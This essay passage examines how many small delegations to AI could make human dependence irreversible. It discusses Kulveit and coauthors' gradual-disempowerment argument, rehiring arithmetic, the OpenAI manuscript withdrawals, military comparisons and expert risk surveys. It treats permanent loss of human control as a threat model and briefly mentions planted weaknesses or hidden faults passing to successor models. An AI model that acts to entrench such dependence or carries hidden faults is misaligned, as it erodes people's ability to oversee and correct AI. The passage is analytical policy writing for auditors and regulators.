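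Rechecking is much easier when people know which results depend on which, as OpenAI's mathematics release shows. On October 6, 2026, the company released a large set of AI-generated results, many with formal versions that a computer can check. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that relied on it, and it revised 14 others. The Rundown AI expects more AI research to bring a similar burden of checking. Few companies can trace dependencies in their software as clearly as OpenAI could in these results, and a planted weakness would be harder to find than a sign error.

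### Can many small delegations become irreversible?

Any one organization might be able to stop using AI, even if all of them could not stop at once. Suppose 100 companies have each replaced 80 analysts, and each plans to rehire 80 if its model fails. An auditor who visits one company might approve its plan. But if all 100 need to rehire at once and 2,000 trained analysts are looking for work, only 25 companies can carry out their plans.

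In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and coauthors apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less need to respond to what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for instance, has less to fear from a strike.

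Each replacement may be sensible for whoever makes it, and those who refuse may lose to competitors. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich from AI can influence the laws that govern it. Kulveit and coauthors conclude that people could permanently lose control without any AI system seeking power, and that making each system obey its owner wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

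Shu and Wei offer a simple model of why work would concentrate in this way. They assume that organizations send tasks to whatever does them best for the price, and that use brings increasing returns, as in Arthur's model. Work then concentrates on an AI system if the system is good enough and cheap enough for long enough. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the model explains how concentration could happen but isn't evidence that it will.

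Critics can object that dependence can be hard to end without being permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for each step toward a permanent loss of control, including the loss of any realistic way to regain it. Societies have recovered from very deep dependence, although it sometimes took decades.

A harder objection is that people would have AI to help them. If AI systems obey their owners, voters and legislators could use them to notice the problem, negotiate rules and enforce them. People would also keep their votes and property, and could tax AI companies to support those whose work had lost its value. The June 2026 order suggests that governments still have a great deal of power, since one letter ended everyone's access to two leading models.

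Kulveit and coauthors could reply that the government restored those models within three weeks, and that it acted against one company while comparable models remained available. Ordering every developer to stop would be far harder. Votes and property also protect people only while institutions respect them, and Kulveit and coauthors argue that institutions would have less reason to do so. It seems too early to say who is right. But their argument gives regulators a good reason to assess many organizations' fallbacks together, since separate audits could all miss a shortage of people.

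### Where the military comparison fails

Armed services keep major weapons for decades, while AI developers replace models every few months. GPT-4o lasted less than two years. A single model is rarely in use long enough to shape a generation of careers, so users and developers should be able to give one up more easily than an army could give up tanks. But their dependence on AI in general can keep growing as the models change. Fast replacement also means that a hidden fault can pass to more successor models before anyone finds it.

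AI companies have no promotion boards like those that promoted naval aviators to admiral. They can hire senior staff from outside, and a researcher who doubts a model can move to a competitor, so the slow process Rosen described explains little about them. Researchers may still defend a model because their pay and reputation depend on its success. An auditor should therefore look at bonuses, shares and product targets instead of promotion rules.

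Commercial rivalry is also more constant than military rivalry. A peacetime army can switch off a system for a week without losing territory, but a company that does so may lose customers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. Competition among developers and states tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest average severity among 24 risks. The experts gave competition a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations continued as they were, and a chance of 10 percent or less if they adopted practical safety measures. These estimates are opinions, but they suggest that the experts thought rivalry could be managed.

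OpenAI's lawyers and researchers both rely on Codex, and each group would need different people and methods to replace it. A military service can plan one fallback for a tank or a drone because each does only a few kinds of work, but a company like OpenAI has no single exit time. Its lawyers might manage without AI by the end of the week, while its engineers might still be checking code months later. An auditor would have to estimate the exit time for each kind of work separately and ask which groups planned to borrow the same people.
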